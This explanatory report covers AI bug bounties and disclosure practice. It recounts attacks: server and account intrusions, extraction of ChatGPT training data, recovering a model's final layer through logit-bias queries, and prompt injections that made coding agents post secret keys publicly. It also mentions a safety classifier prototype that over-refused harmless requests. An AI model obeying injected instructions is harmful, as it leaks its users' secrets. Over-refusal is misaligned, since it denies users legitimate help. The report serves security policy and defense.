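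On July 23, Hacktron began looking at how Discourse handled images, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. The first attempts to write an attack failed, according to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That evening Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and the team had a working attack the next day.

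On July 25 things moved quickly (times are in UTC):

- **05:00–06:00.** The team took control of the forum's server.
- **08:00–10:00.** It sent a report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd.
- **13:30–15:30.** It used an OpenAI employee's account to propose a harmless change in the internal repository, as proof of access. It then added this to the report, contacted friends at OpenAI and stopped testing.
- **22:49.** OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side.

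Hacktron also reported the forum's flaw to Discourse, which had a fix ready on July 27 and published a warning the next day. OpenAI limited what the forum's tokens could do and revoked the affected ones. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds important software and algorithms, but they believed it does not hold the weights of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI paid $6,500 on September 1, 38 days after the report. In a comment with the award, it pointed out that its rules "explicitly excluded" testing against the forum and said the money was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse".

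rootxharsh and colleagues printed that comment in their timeline without disputing it. They thanked the companies for their "attention to detail and fast resolution", and if they thought $6,500 was too little, they did not say so there. OpenAI later brought Hacktron in to look for flaws in its systems, which may have been worth far more to the firm than the award.

The team had also taken a legal risk, because the forum was outside the policy that researchers must follow to be covered by OpenAI's safe harbor. HotHardware noted in 2025 that OpenAI also does not promise to defend researchers against claims by other companies, so the team depended on the goodwill of both Discourse and OpenAI. After reporting the problem, the team went from the forum into an employee's account. This left no doubt about the danger, but many programs would want a researcher to stop earlier.

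### Parameter and the shared link

Three months later, researchers at another firm, Parameter, showed that an attacker could read someone's private ChatGPT conversations by getting them to open a link. ChatGPT lets users publish a conversation as a web page, and the researchers built one that ran their code in the account of anyone who opened it while signed in. In *Do the Math*, Goyal (2026) blamed a combination of features that were harmless separately. The main flaw was that MathLive, a library ChatGPT used for its graphs, accepted messages without checking who had sent them.

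The code could list a victim's conversations, open one she had never shared and send the text to an outside server. It could also act on the site as the victim, so Goyal described it as an account takeover. Parameter tested it only on accounts its researchers controlled and found no sign that anyone had used it against real people.

Parameter reported the flaw on October 18, according to the news site Infobae. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its rating from P2 to P1 on October 21, and fixed it on October 26. Parameter published its account two days later. The award was $5,000. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, the software developer Willison (2026) called this "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious".

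OpenAI announced its new rewards five days after Parameter's critical post. The scheme has five loyalty tiers and presumably took longer than five days to design, so the criticism probably didn't prompt it.

OpenAI will also use the new ranges for reports it has not yet paid for. If a finding paid for in the 30 days before the announcement would now earn more, OpenAI will pay the difference, counting only the base award and the loyalty bonus. Hacktron's award came about a month too early to qualify. Parameter was paid between October 18, when it sent its report, and October 31, when Willison mentioned the payment, so its award falls within the 30 days.

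If OpenAI puts Parameter's finding at the top of the new range for critical flaws in core products, it owes the firm another $25,000, plus any loyalty bonus. There is no public sign yet that it has paid this. Punto Informatico's report on the new scheme still listed the firm's reward as $5,000.

The payment for this finding also depends heavily on its grade. The finding resembles OpenAI's $51,577 example of a critical flaw, a one-click account takeover. It also resembles the $171,925 example of an exceptional flaw, which Volný's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* describes as a hypothetical flaw that exposes other people's conversations. A researcher whose report fits both descriptions can expect an argument over the grade, which OpenAI decides.

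### Whether $5,000 and $6,500 were too low

By OpenAI's price list at the time, these rewards were not low. Its example puts the old reward for a one-click takeover at $6,500. Hacktron got that amount and Parameter got about three-quarters of it. Uzonyi, whose report about a stranger's apparent medical records was also eventually graded P1, got $2,000. But since March 2025 OpenAI could pay up to $100,000 for an exceptional finding. It evidently did not think these findings qualified, although it soon afterward used a flaw very similar to Parameter's as its example of one that would.

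Other companies have paid more for comparable work. Meta paid Sandeep Hodkasia of the security firm AppSecure $10,000 for finding a flaw that let any logged-in user of its AI service, by changing a number, read other people's prompts and the answers, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts*. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025. The best comparison for Hacktron is with Jaiswal's own earlier bounties. Meta had paid him $115,000 and Apple $50,000 for flaws that let him run code on their servers, according to Hacktron's *Harsh Jaiswal*, a profile on the firm's site.

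| What the finder could do | Company | Award |
|---|---|---|
| See what looked like a stranger's medical records, once | OpenAI, 2026 | $2,000 |
| Read private chats and act as the user, if the victim opens a link | OpenAI, 2026 | $5,000 |
| Enter employees' accounts and an internal code repository | OpenAI, 2026 | $6,500 |
| Read other users' prompts and answers by changing a number | Meta, 2025 | $10,000 |
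| Run code on the company's servers | Apple | $50,000 |
| Run code on the company's servers | Meta | $115,000 |

The flaws are not equivalent. Meta's AI flaw needed no action from the victim, while Parameter's needed the victim to open a link. Jaiswal's earlier attacks were on servers owned by the companies that paid him, while Hacktron's code ran on Discourse's servers. Still, it is hard to conclude from the table that OpenAI was paying the going rate.

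Google's dedicated AI program offered up to $20,000 when it opened in October 2025, over three times what OpenAI was paying for a typical serious flaw but less than OpenAI's new $30,000. SecurityWeek reports that Google is also restructuring its bounties to put more weight on complex memory errors, the type of flaw found in libheif. Google paid researchers $17 million across all its programs in 2025, while OpenAI seems to have spent about $123,000 in a year, but Google's bounties cover a browser and a phone operating system as well as its AI products.

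Another way to judge the awards is by the hours of work behind them. Hacktron says it took less than 72 hours to get from the first discovery to the repository. If three people worked eight hours a day for three days, $6,500 comes to about $90 an hour, before the cost of the AI models. That is decent pay for a freelancer, but it leaves out the team's earlier research, which included a few months of studying AI companies. If the three had spent even one full month on OpenAI beforehand, or about 480 hours between them, the rate drops to about $12 an hour. Bounties also don't pay for the many investigations that find nothing.

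Security firms can recover the cost of their research in other ways. Hacktron later traced the same image library through products from Slack, Meta and GitHub, so it could use one piece of research on many targets. Both firms also got publicity, and Hacktron sells security services. A person who hunts for bugs alone in the evenings has only the award. Low rewards therefore probably deter security companies less than they deter the hobbyists and freelancers for whom bounties were a way into security work.

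Excluding third-party software is reasonable, because OpenAI can't authorize attacks on Discourse's servers, and paying for them would encourage people to break into its suppliers. But the rule is awkward here because the danger came from the connection between the two companies. OpenAI's tokens were too powerful, and the way to prove it was to take some from the forum, as an attacker could have done regardless of who owned the server.

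OpenAI compromised by paying for its own half of the problem. It could also have based the payment on the consequences of that half. Access to employees' accounts and internal code would seem to warrant a larger bounty than the hijacking of a single ChatGPT account. Microsoft has moved in this direction by extending its bounty to other companies' code, although this doesn't necessarily allow researchers to test other companies' servers.

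What a criminal or a spy agency might pay for a flaw is a limited guide to what a bounty should be, though critics of low bounties sometimes make the comparison. A rival or a foreign government would surely have paid more than $6,500 for a way into OpenAI's code. But OpenAI closed its side of Hacktron's route for everyone within a day of hearing about it, so a buyer could have lost access at any moment. Brokers mostly want flaws in software that people install on their own devices, where an attack can keep working for months. Selling stolen code or private chats is also a serious crime, and few people who sign up for bounty programs are choosing between that and a payment from Bugcrowd.

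Researchers more often choose between one company's bounty and another's, or between bounties and ordinary paid work, than between a bounty and the black market, so Meta's $115,000 is more relevant to OpenAI than any black-market price. Some researchers may also keep a finding to themselves, as Charlie Miller did with his Safari attack when Apple offered him nothing.

AI gives companies reasons both to lower bounties and to raise them. It makes flaws less work to find, as Hacktron's three days suggest, so a given bounty buys more work than it used to. It also lets attackers find flaws sooner, which makes an early warning more valuable. OpenAI is also looking for its own flaws with its own models. During an earlier security drive it had a quarter of its product engineers investigate suspicious findings and prepare fixes with Codex, Volný reported, and it is now bringing in Cathedral Systems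 to help test its defenses. If the models catch the simple bugs, outsiders will mostly be useful for finding the rest, such as Parameter's chain of harmless-looking features, and it would make sense to pay a lot for those and little for simple bugs.

### What would show that higher pay works

Bigger rewards can attract worse reports as well as better ones. Suppose an AI-written report costs its sender a dollar. At an average reward of $591, the sender breaks even if one report in 591 earns a reward. If the average reward quadruples, one in about 2,400 is enough. A 15% bonus for good reports does not discourage people who send junk, because they would not earn it anyway. Limits on accounts with poor records, or a deposit like the one Firedancer's team requires, would discourage them more.

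Clubic notes that OpenAI does not present its new scheme as an answer to the large number of unreliable reports, so the company has not promised that higher pay will bring in a larger share of reliable ones. Counting reports before and after November 2 would not show whether it does, because AI tools are also changing the number of reports.

Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a free tool for copying files to online storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month of 2026. About 75% contained something that needed attention, according to a comment that Willison quoted. If rclone had introduced a generous bounty that month, the increase would have looked like the bounty's effect. Curl's numbers are just as hard to interpret.

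A fair test of whether higher rewards bring in more valid reports would compare similar flaws that earn different rewards at the same time. OpenAI already has the data for one. In spring 2025 it doubled rewards for one family of flaws for about five weeks and left the others unchanged. If the increase worked, valid reports of that family should have risen relative to the rest, without an equal drop in May. An equal drop would mean researchers had only hurried or held back findings to catch the bonus.

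OpenAI plans short campaigns that pay extra for reports on newly launched features. It could test the effect of the bonus by choosing at random which features get it. It would then need to compare features with and without the bonus on the share of reports that are valid, the severity of the flaws, and the staff hours spent on each valid report. The people who grade severity should not know which features carry the bonus, because they may grade reports on those features more generously.

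It would also help to know which of the flaws OpenAI's own models had missed. An outside report is much less valuable if the company's tools would have found the same bug the following week. Running those tools on the version of the product that a researcher tested would give a rough answer. Doing this for a few hundred reports would show whether $30,000 pays for findings that OpenAI can't get from its own software.

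## Publishing findings and warning other companies

A company that has paid for a report often still controls when the public hears about it. Parameter published its account of the shared-link flaw in ChatGPT two days after OpenAI fixed it, but OpenAI let Uzonyi publish only part of what he knew about his P1 finding.

### Deadlines, consent and contracts

Researchers who set a fixed deadline, as Google's Project Zero does, decide when to publish, and the vendor knows the date from the first day. But those who join a bounty program usually agree to wait for the vendor's consent. Some programs also require a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the work secret. One is OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026 and pays for universal jailbreaks on biological topics. The table compares the terms of four programs.

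| Program | Condition on publishing | Time limit for the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty (older copy of the rules) | Details stay confidential "until authorized for release by OpenAI's security team" | Aims to authorize within 90 days of the report |
| OpenAI, biology bounty (2026) | An NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" | None stated |
| Anthropic, security bounty (May 2026) | No disclosure to anyone "until you have received written confirmation from us" | None stated |
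| Google, AI bounty (2024) | "Reasonable notice before any disclosure", and time to fix the flaw if the researcher wants a reward | None, since the researcher decides |

OpenAI may have changed its security rules since this copy, which still lists a top reward of $20,000. In it, the 90 days are only a target, and the researcher gains no right to publish if the security team misses it. requilence avoided Bugcrowd because of terms like these, and so was free to post a warning after 47 days. Under its newer and slightly more generous policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI asks researchers to stay quiet while it works on a fix and promises to agree on a timeline with them afterward. Its Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules as the security bounty, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek.

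Anthropic tells researchers, "We fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover." It asks only to coordinate the timing, but in practice Anthropic decides the timing, because researchers need its written confirmation before publishing and it has no deadline for giving it. A researcher who never received confirmation would have to stay silent or risk losing her legal protection, since the company's promise not to sue covers people who disclose flaws in accordance with the policy.

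Google lets researchers decide which flaws to disclose and how. Its bounty team wrote in 2024, in answer to questions about AI products, that "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers who publish before Google has had time to fix a flaw lose the reward, but Google staff often comment on drafts that researchers send them. The weak point is the requirement of "reasonable notice", which could mean a week or six months.

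OpenAI's biology bounty is the strictest of the four. The company made it permanent in July 2026, and applicants still have to sign the NDA before testing, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Anthropic has loosened the secrecy terms of Project Glasswing, whose partners use its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities. It originally required partners to keep their findings inside the program, but in May 2026 it began letting them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026).

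### Making ChatGPT recite its training data

Academics who test a model outside a bounty program can set their own deadline for publishing. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much of a model's training text an outsider can get it to repeat word for word. This matters for privacy because companies train models on web text, which can include personal details.

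The team came from Google DeepMind and five universities. They began with open models, whose training data anyone can search, and found that larger models reproduced more of it. ChatGPT seemed to reproduce almost none of its training data, probably because OpenAI had trained it to answer like an assistant. The team then found a kind of prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, stop answering like an assistant and continue in the style of ordinary web pages. It then produced training data about 150 times as often as it normally did.

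Chatbots can invent fluent text, as requilence discovered, so the team had to show that the text they extracted was real. They merged several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for word-for-word matches. For the open models, they counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. When they had compared new articles with older training data, they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They recovered more than ten thousand examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees and estimated that further queries would yield over ten times as many.

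Nasr and colleagues discovered the attack on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, at the end of November. They also shared their findings with the makers of the other models they had studied. In their disclosure statement they wrote that they believed it was now safe to publish, but did not name any change OpenAI had made.

The 90-day delay kept the explanation from attackers, but the method was already public. By early August, before the team had contacted OpenAI, several other people had found the same trick, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter. None of them realized that the odd text was training data.

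OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. The attack worked on gpt-3.5-turbo but on no other production model the team tried, so it may well not work on the newer ones. Memorization is less likely to have gone away, since larger models recited more of their training data. The paper also warned companies not to use language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. Someone choosing a chatbot for a clinic could act on that advice whether or not OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

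### Recovering part of a model

In March 2024, several of the same researchers published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024), which showed that ordinary customers could work out the final layer of some commercial models from the models' answers.

A language model's last step turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token the model could write next. It multiplies the list by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token and *h* columns, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 4,096. If *h* were 2, all the lists of scores would lie on one plane, however many tokens there were.

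An attacker can use this to find *h*, the model's width, which companies usually keep secret. She sends random prompts and collects the lists of scores. The first *h* lists are independent of one another, but every further list is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors blur this cutoff slightly, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in how much each additional direction contributes. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation yields *W*, apart from an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

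OpenAI's service did not show the raw scores, which the paper writes as *z*. It gave log probabilities, *y*, for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. By adding a large bias *B*, the team could push an unlikely token *i* into the top five beside the model's usual favorite, *R*. Turning scores into log probabilities subtracts the same amount from each one, so that amount disappears when the two are compared:

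*z*(R) − *z*(i) = *y*(R) − *y*(i) + *B*

If *B* is 100 and the service reports about 0 for the unlikely token and −85 for the favorite, the favorite's real score is 15 points higher than the unlikely token's. Repeating this for every token, four at a time, gives the full list of scores for one prompt.

Recovering the whole final layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and about $12 for babbage. Finding the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that recovering the full final layer of these versions would cost $2,000 to $8,000, and chose not to do it in order to keep the weights secure.

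Nasr and colleagues had set a deadline, but Carlini and colleagues negotiated with OpenAI. They got its approval before extracting anything, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. They agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but published the widths of three models that OpenAI had since retired. They also warned every company whose service they knew to be vulnerable, including Google, and sent advance copies of the paper to companies whose services might be.

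OpenAI and Google changed their services before the paper came out, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests stopping customers from combining a bias with log probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias option would be more thorough, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as restricting output to a fixed format. The authors doubted that companies could hide the scores completely in the long run. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer.

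The cooperation went well, but the team had unusually good connections. Many of its members worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. Even so, the five OpenAI models they attacked were the only commercial ones for which they could get permission in advance. A student with the same idea and no contacts might have had to choose between testing without permission and dropping it. Under the older copy of OpenAI's bounty rules, the company may, in a few cases, reward academic research on subjects that include the disclosure of model weights and of training data.

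### Why many fixes leave no public record

People who run software use CVE records to learn that their copy is vulnerable and needs an update. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so when the company fixes a flaw there, every user gets the fix at once. That is probably why OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, such as an app, but not to flaws on its servers. It also doesn't assign them to misconfigurations, or to flaws it considers unimportant or impossible to exploit.

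By this rule Parameter's account takeover would presumably get no CVE. The public knows about it because Parameter wrote about it.

A published record is useful for more than updating. A customer may want to know whether strangers could read her chats last spring, even if they no longer can. Other companies could check whether they have made the same mistake, and researchers could count how often chatbots leak data. Credit also depends on a record. OpenAI promises to name researchers who ask for it in any advisory it publishes, so they don't get that credit if it publishes none.

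### Two kinds of hijacked assistant

Microsoft has shown that a company can issue a CVE for a hosted AI service. It issued one for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs found and named. Copilot answers an office worker's questions by fetching relevant emails and files and passing them to a language model. An attacker could email the worker hidden instructions that made Copilot leak whatever internal data it was handling, even if the worker clicked nothing.

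Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. At least 90 days passed between the report and the fix, counting from January 31 to May 1. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, the same date as the CVE record. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy of that record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and describes it in one sentence.

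SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* added that the company had thanked Aim Labs. By the usual reasoning about hosted services, Microsoft did not need to issue a CVE because customers had nothing to do, though it issued one anyway. The CVE record has little detail, but security managers can find it, and it confirms the researchers' account.

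A similar set of flaws was handled differently a few months later. Security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked AI agents that programmers attach to their GitHub projects, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. These agents read proposed changes and comments, which anyone can submit on many projects.

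Guan put instructions for Anthropic's agent in the title of a proposed change, and the agent followed them and posted the project's secret keys in a public comment. Google's agent published its own key after reading a fake section of "trusted" text. Guan hid the instructions for Copilot Agent, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, in a part of the page that the agent reads but people cannot see.

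Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub all paid bounties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 in November and paid $100. GitHub at first dismissed the finding as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. The amount Google paid is not public. None of the three issued a CVE or an advisory, though Anthropic expanded the security section of its documentation.

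The $100 payment seems low for a flaw scored 9.4, but it matches a rule in Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026, which offer $100 for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation. If that rule explains the payment, Anthropic treated the flaw as a danger for users to manage, which they can do only if they know about it.

Silence was also harder to justify here than for a flaw on a company's own servers because, as The Next Web pointed out, some projects were still running older versions of these agents. Without a CVE, the scanning tools that many companies use to find outdated software would not warn them. CVE records exist to warn such users, yet they got no notice, while Copilot's office customers got one they could not act on.

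One argument in the companies' favor is that prompt injection has no certain fix, so there may be no safe version to recommend. But EchoLeak was also a prompt injection, and it got its identifier from the same corporate group that made the decision on Copilot Agent. Anthropic has also changed its practice in at least one case. In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat conference presented another way to hijack its coding agent through a GitHub post, and the company released several patches and assigned a CVE, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

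### One flaw, several companies

Guan had to report much the same trick to three companies, and each made its own decision about it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, researchers who find a flaw that affects several AI services should report it to each one separately. Anthropic promises never to stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw elsewhere.

FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, would let a researcher warn all the affected companies with one form. Before building it, they compared 12 existing systems. OpenAI runs two of these, and Anthropic and Google run one each. The rest are public databases of AI incidents and systems run by security bodies such as CERT/CC and the US government's CISA, or by organizations such as Mozilla and the OECD.

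Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came from incident databases, security agencies, safety groups, bounty platforms and policy bodies. People who submit reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. Longpre's team grouped what it learned into five problems.

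1. Researchers have trouble finding the right channel. Many who study AI did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had one, and fewer still had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. It is also unclear what happens to a report afterward. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and nine allow public disclosure.
2. The systems define their scope differently and sort flaws into categories that do not match. Google, for instance, names four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its bounty.
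3. The forms ask for different things. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, has 53. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, which recipients need to know when they decide what to handle first.
4. Reports seldom travel. Eight systems coordinate with other organizations to some extent, but there is little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they get or share them with competitors.
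5. Few systems offer guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children produced by an image generator. A well-meaning reporter could break the law by attaching it.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends. The other answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

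She then names the affected systems, and the form suggests recipients from a list of dozens of AI developers, security agencies and databases. She can download the finished report and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send copies to the recipients she picks. FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. Each copy is in a standard format that software can read, so a company can load it straight into its own tracking system.

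CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped with the design, and several of the organizations involved have committed to receiving its reports. Nobody has yet measured whether it makes people report more flaws or whether companies handle the reports faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. Their evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before, and pointed out confusing terms and missing options. The experts were mostly from North America and Europe.

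Sending one report everywhere seems likely to conflict with the terms of some bounties. Anthropic forbids researchers to tell any third party about a flaw before it confirms in writing. It exempts similar flaws in other companies' services, but a public incident database is not another affected company. OpenAI wants bounty hunters to communicate through Bugcrowd, so a report that arrives by another route may not earn a reward. A researcher who wants to be paid would still have to read each company's rules.

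The other difficulty is junk reports. If a false report takes an hour to check, sending it to ten companies takes up ten hours of their time in total, while the sender fills in only one form. Longpre and colleagues recognize that people could abuse the sending function without proper access controls. Bugcrowd and HackerOne now limit or rank reporters by their track records, but a system that stores nothing and doesn't ask reporters to identify themselves has no track records to use.

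### What European law now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, makes some reporting compulsory. Vendors had previously shared such information mostly voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026). Manufacturers must report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. These duties have applied since September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, and the remaining rules follow on December 11, 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online tool for these reports, which it describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

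It is less clear whether the duties cover chatbots. The Act applies to "products with digital elements" that connect to another device or a network, a category that McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* calls broad. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this includes a product's "remote data processing solutions", roughly the distant servers it relies on. A coding agent installed on a computer therefore seems to be covered, and a chatbot's phone app may bring its servers under the Act too. A chatbot used only through a website is a harder case, because there may be no product for its servers to be part of.

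Even where the Act applies, it would have changed little in the cases above. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Guan's attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The Act does not require vendors to report a flaw that only a researcher knows about, so whether anyone else learns of it still depends on the vendor's policy.

### When nobody can fully fix the flaw

When a flaw cannot be completely fixed, publishing it remains risky, and the public's wait for details under coordinated disclosure never quite ends. The hardest case is a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, because knowing the prompt would not help ordinary users protect themselves, but someone with bad intentions could use it the same day. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep such prompts secret by contract.

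The argument is weaker for ordinary jailbreaks. If the supply is unlimited, as Google suspects, publishing one gives an attacker little they couldn't find elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues observe that many people already post jailbreaks on social media, partly because reporting them is so confusing. Strict terms bind only the people who report through official channels.

Users have a stronger claim to be told about prompt injection than about other flaws, because they can do something about it. A programmer who knows that an agent may follow instructions in a stranger's comment can keep secret keys out of its reach or require a person to approve what it posts. These measures work even against attacks that nobody has reported yet, so a warning can help users without including the exact text of an attack.

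Keeping a flaw secret also works only if nobody else finds it. Others stumbled on the ChatGPT trick within a month, and another team discovered the model-stealing attack at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues, who argued that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it. The chance of rediscovery is a good reason to limit how long a flaw is kept secret. Publishing immediately would not necessarily have been better, though, because waiting gave OpenAI and Google time to act against model stealing.

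As a compromise, researchers can publish a warning without explaining how to carry out the attack. The warning would list the affected products, the possible damage, what users can do and how often the attack still works after the company's countermeasures. However, readers cannot check such a warning, and requilence's turned out to be wrong. A warning that a vendor or a coordinator such as CERT/CC has confirmed would be more reliable.

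Rules requiring a vendor's consent to publish are poorly suited to flaws that may take years to fix, because the company can truthfully say all that time that it is still working on the problem. A deadline could apply to the warning even where one makes no sense for the fix. Anthropic, for example, could promise to approve or refuse a researcher's request to publish within the same 30 or 45 days that it gives other vendors.

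The NDA for OpenAI's biology bounty could be narrower too. It covers findings and communications as well as prompts, so as written, it would bar participants from telling the public that OpenAI had left a serious jailbreak working for months. OpenAI could keep every prompt secret and still publish how many universal jailbreaks people had found and how long each one kept working after it was reported.

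## Paid tests of model safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their main public bounties but pay for universal jailbreaks in separate programs. In those programs, the company picks one safeguard, writes the questions a tester must get the model to answer, and usually chooses the testers. An earlier test, at a hacker conference in 2023, let in thousands of people and covered many kinds of failure.

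### The DEF CON test of 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, a yearly conference in Las Vegas. Two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organized the test with AI Village, which runs events at the conference, and the White House backed it. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Microsoft also took part, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

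Each contestant had 50 minutes and 21 tasks to choose from, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. One task was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to get it to give false information about the law. Contestants did not know which company's model they were attacking. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for judging and earned points if it was accepted. The winners received a graphics card.

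The judges sometimes disagreed. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a task in which contestants had to make a model say that one group of people was worth less than another. One contestant got it to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was only about the job's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, thought the model was ranking people, because people do not become doctors at random.

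*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 17,469 conversations, and contestants submitted 2,702 attempts, about one for every six. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported when the results came out in 2024 that judges accepted 76% of submissions about faulty math, 61% about false geography and 45% about false legal information. They accepted only 20% of submissions meant to show a model excusing human rights violations. One well-known trick failed in all 580 tries.

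Contestants submitted only what they thought would count, so these percentages measure how often the judges agreed with them. The 76%, for example, is not the rate at which chatbots make arithmetic errors.

The results also don't show which company's model did worst. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the organizers' report, explains that the conversations were not labeled by company. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with extra filters. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that the companies' agreements were "more constraining than I'd like", and that it had been hard to get the companies to come at all.

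The organizers avoided this problem the next year by testing a single open model, OLMo, so nobody needed a company's permission to publish the results. Participants had to show that the model did not match its documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with claims no model could meet. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first one.

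### Why jailbreaks get programs of their own

A company that pays for jailbreaks has to define what counts as one, and it can do this with a fixed set of questions. For example, it might write ten questions about biological weapons that its model must never answer, and pay only for a single technique that gets detailed answers to all ten. The company then avoids having to judge a jailbreak's impact or pay for an endless supply, two of the problems that Google raised.

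Choosing the testers also lets a company distinguish them from abusers. Anthropic, however, says it invites testers because it can answer reports from a small group quickly.

Anthropic was early to pay outsiders who find safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. By August 2024 it was already running a small invitation-only bounty for its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case when it wrote that month that no technology company had a formal process for such payments. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies in July 2025, it listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. OpenAI opened its own that month.

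### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's August 2024 bug bounty program offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard the company had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The safeguard consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic writes down what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and what is forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas. It then has Claude generate thousands of examples of each and trains the classifiers on them.

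Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported the outcome. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated total of at least 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a technique that worked on all ten. However, the prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests, which makes a safeguard easier to defend but less useful to customers.

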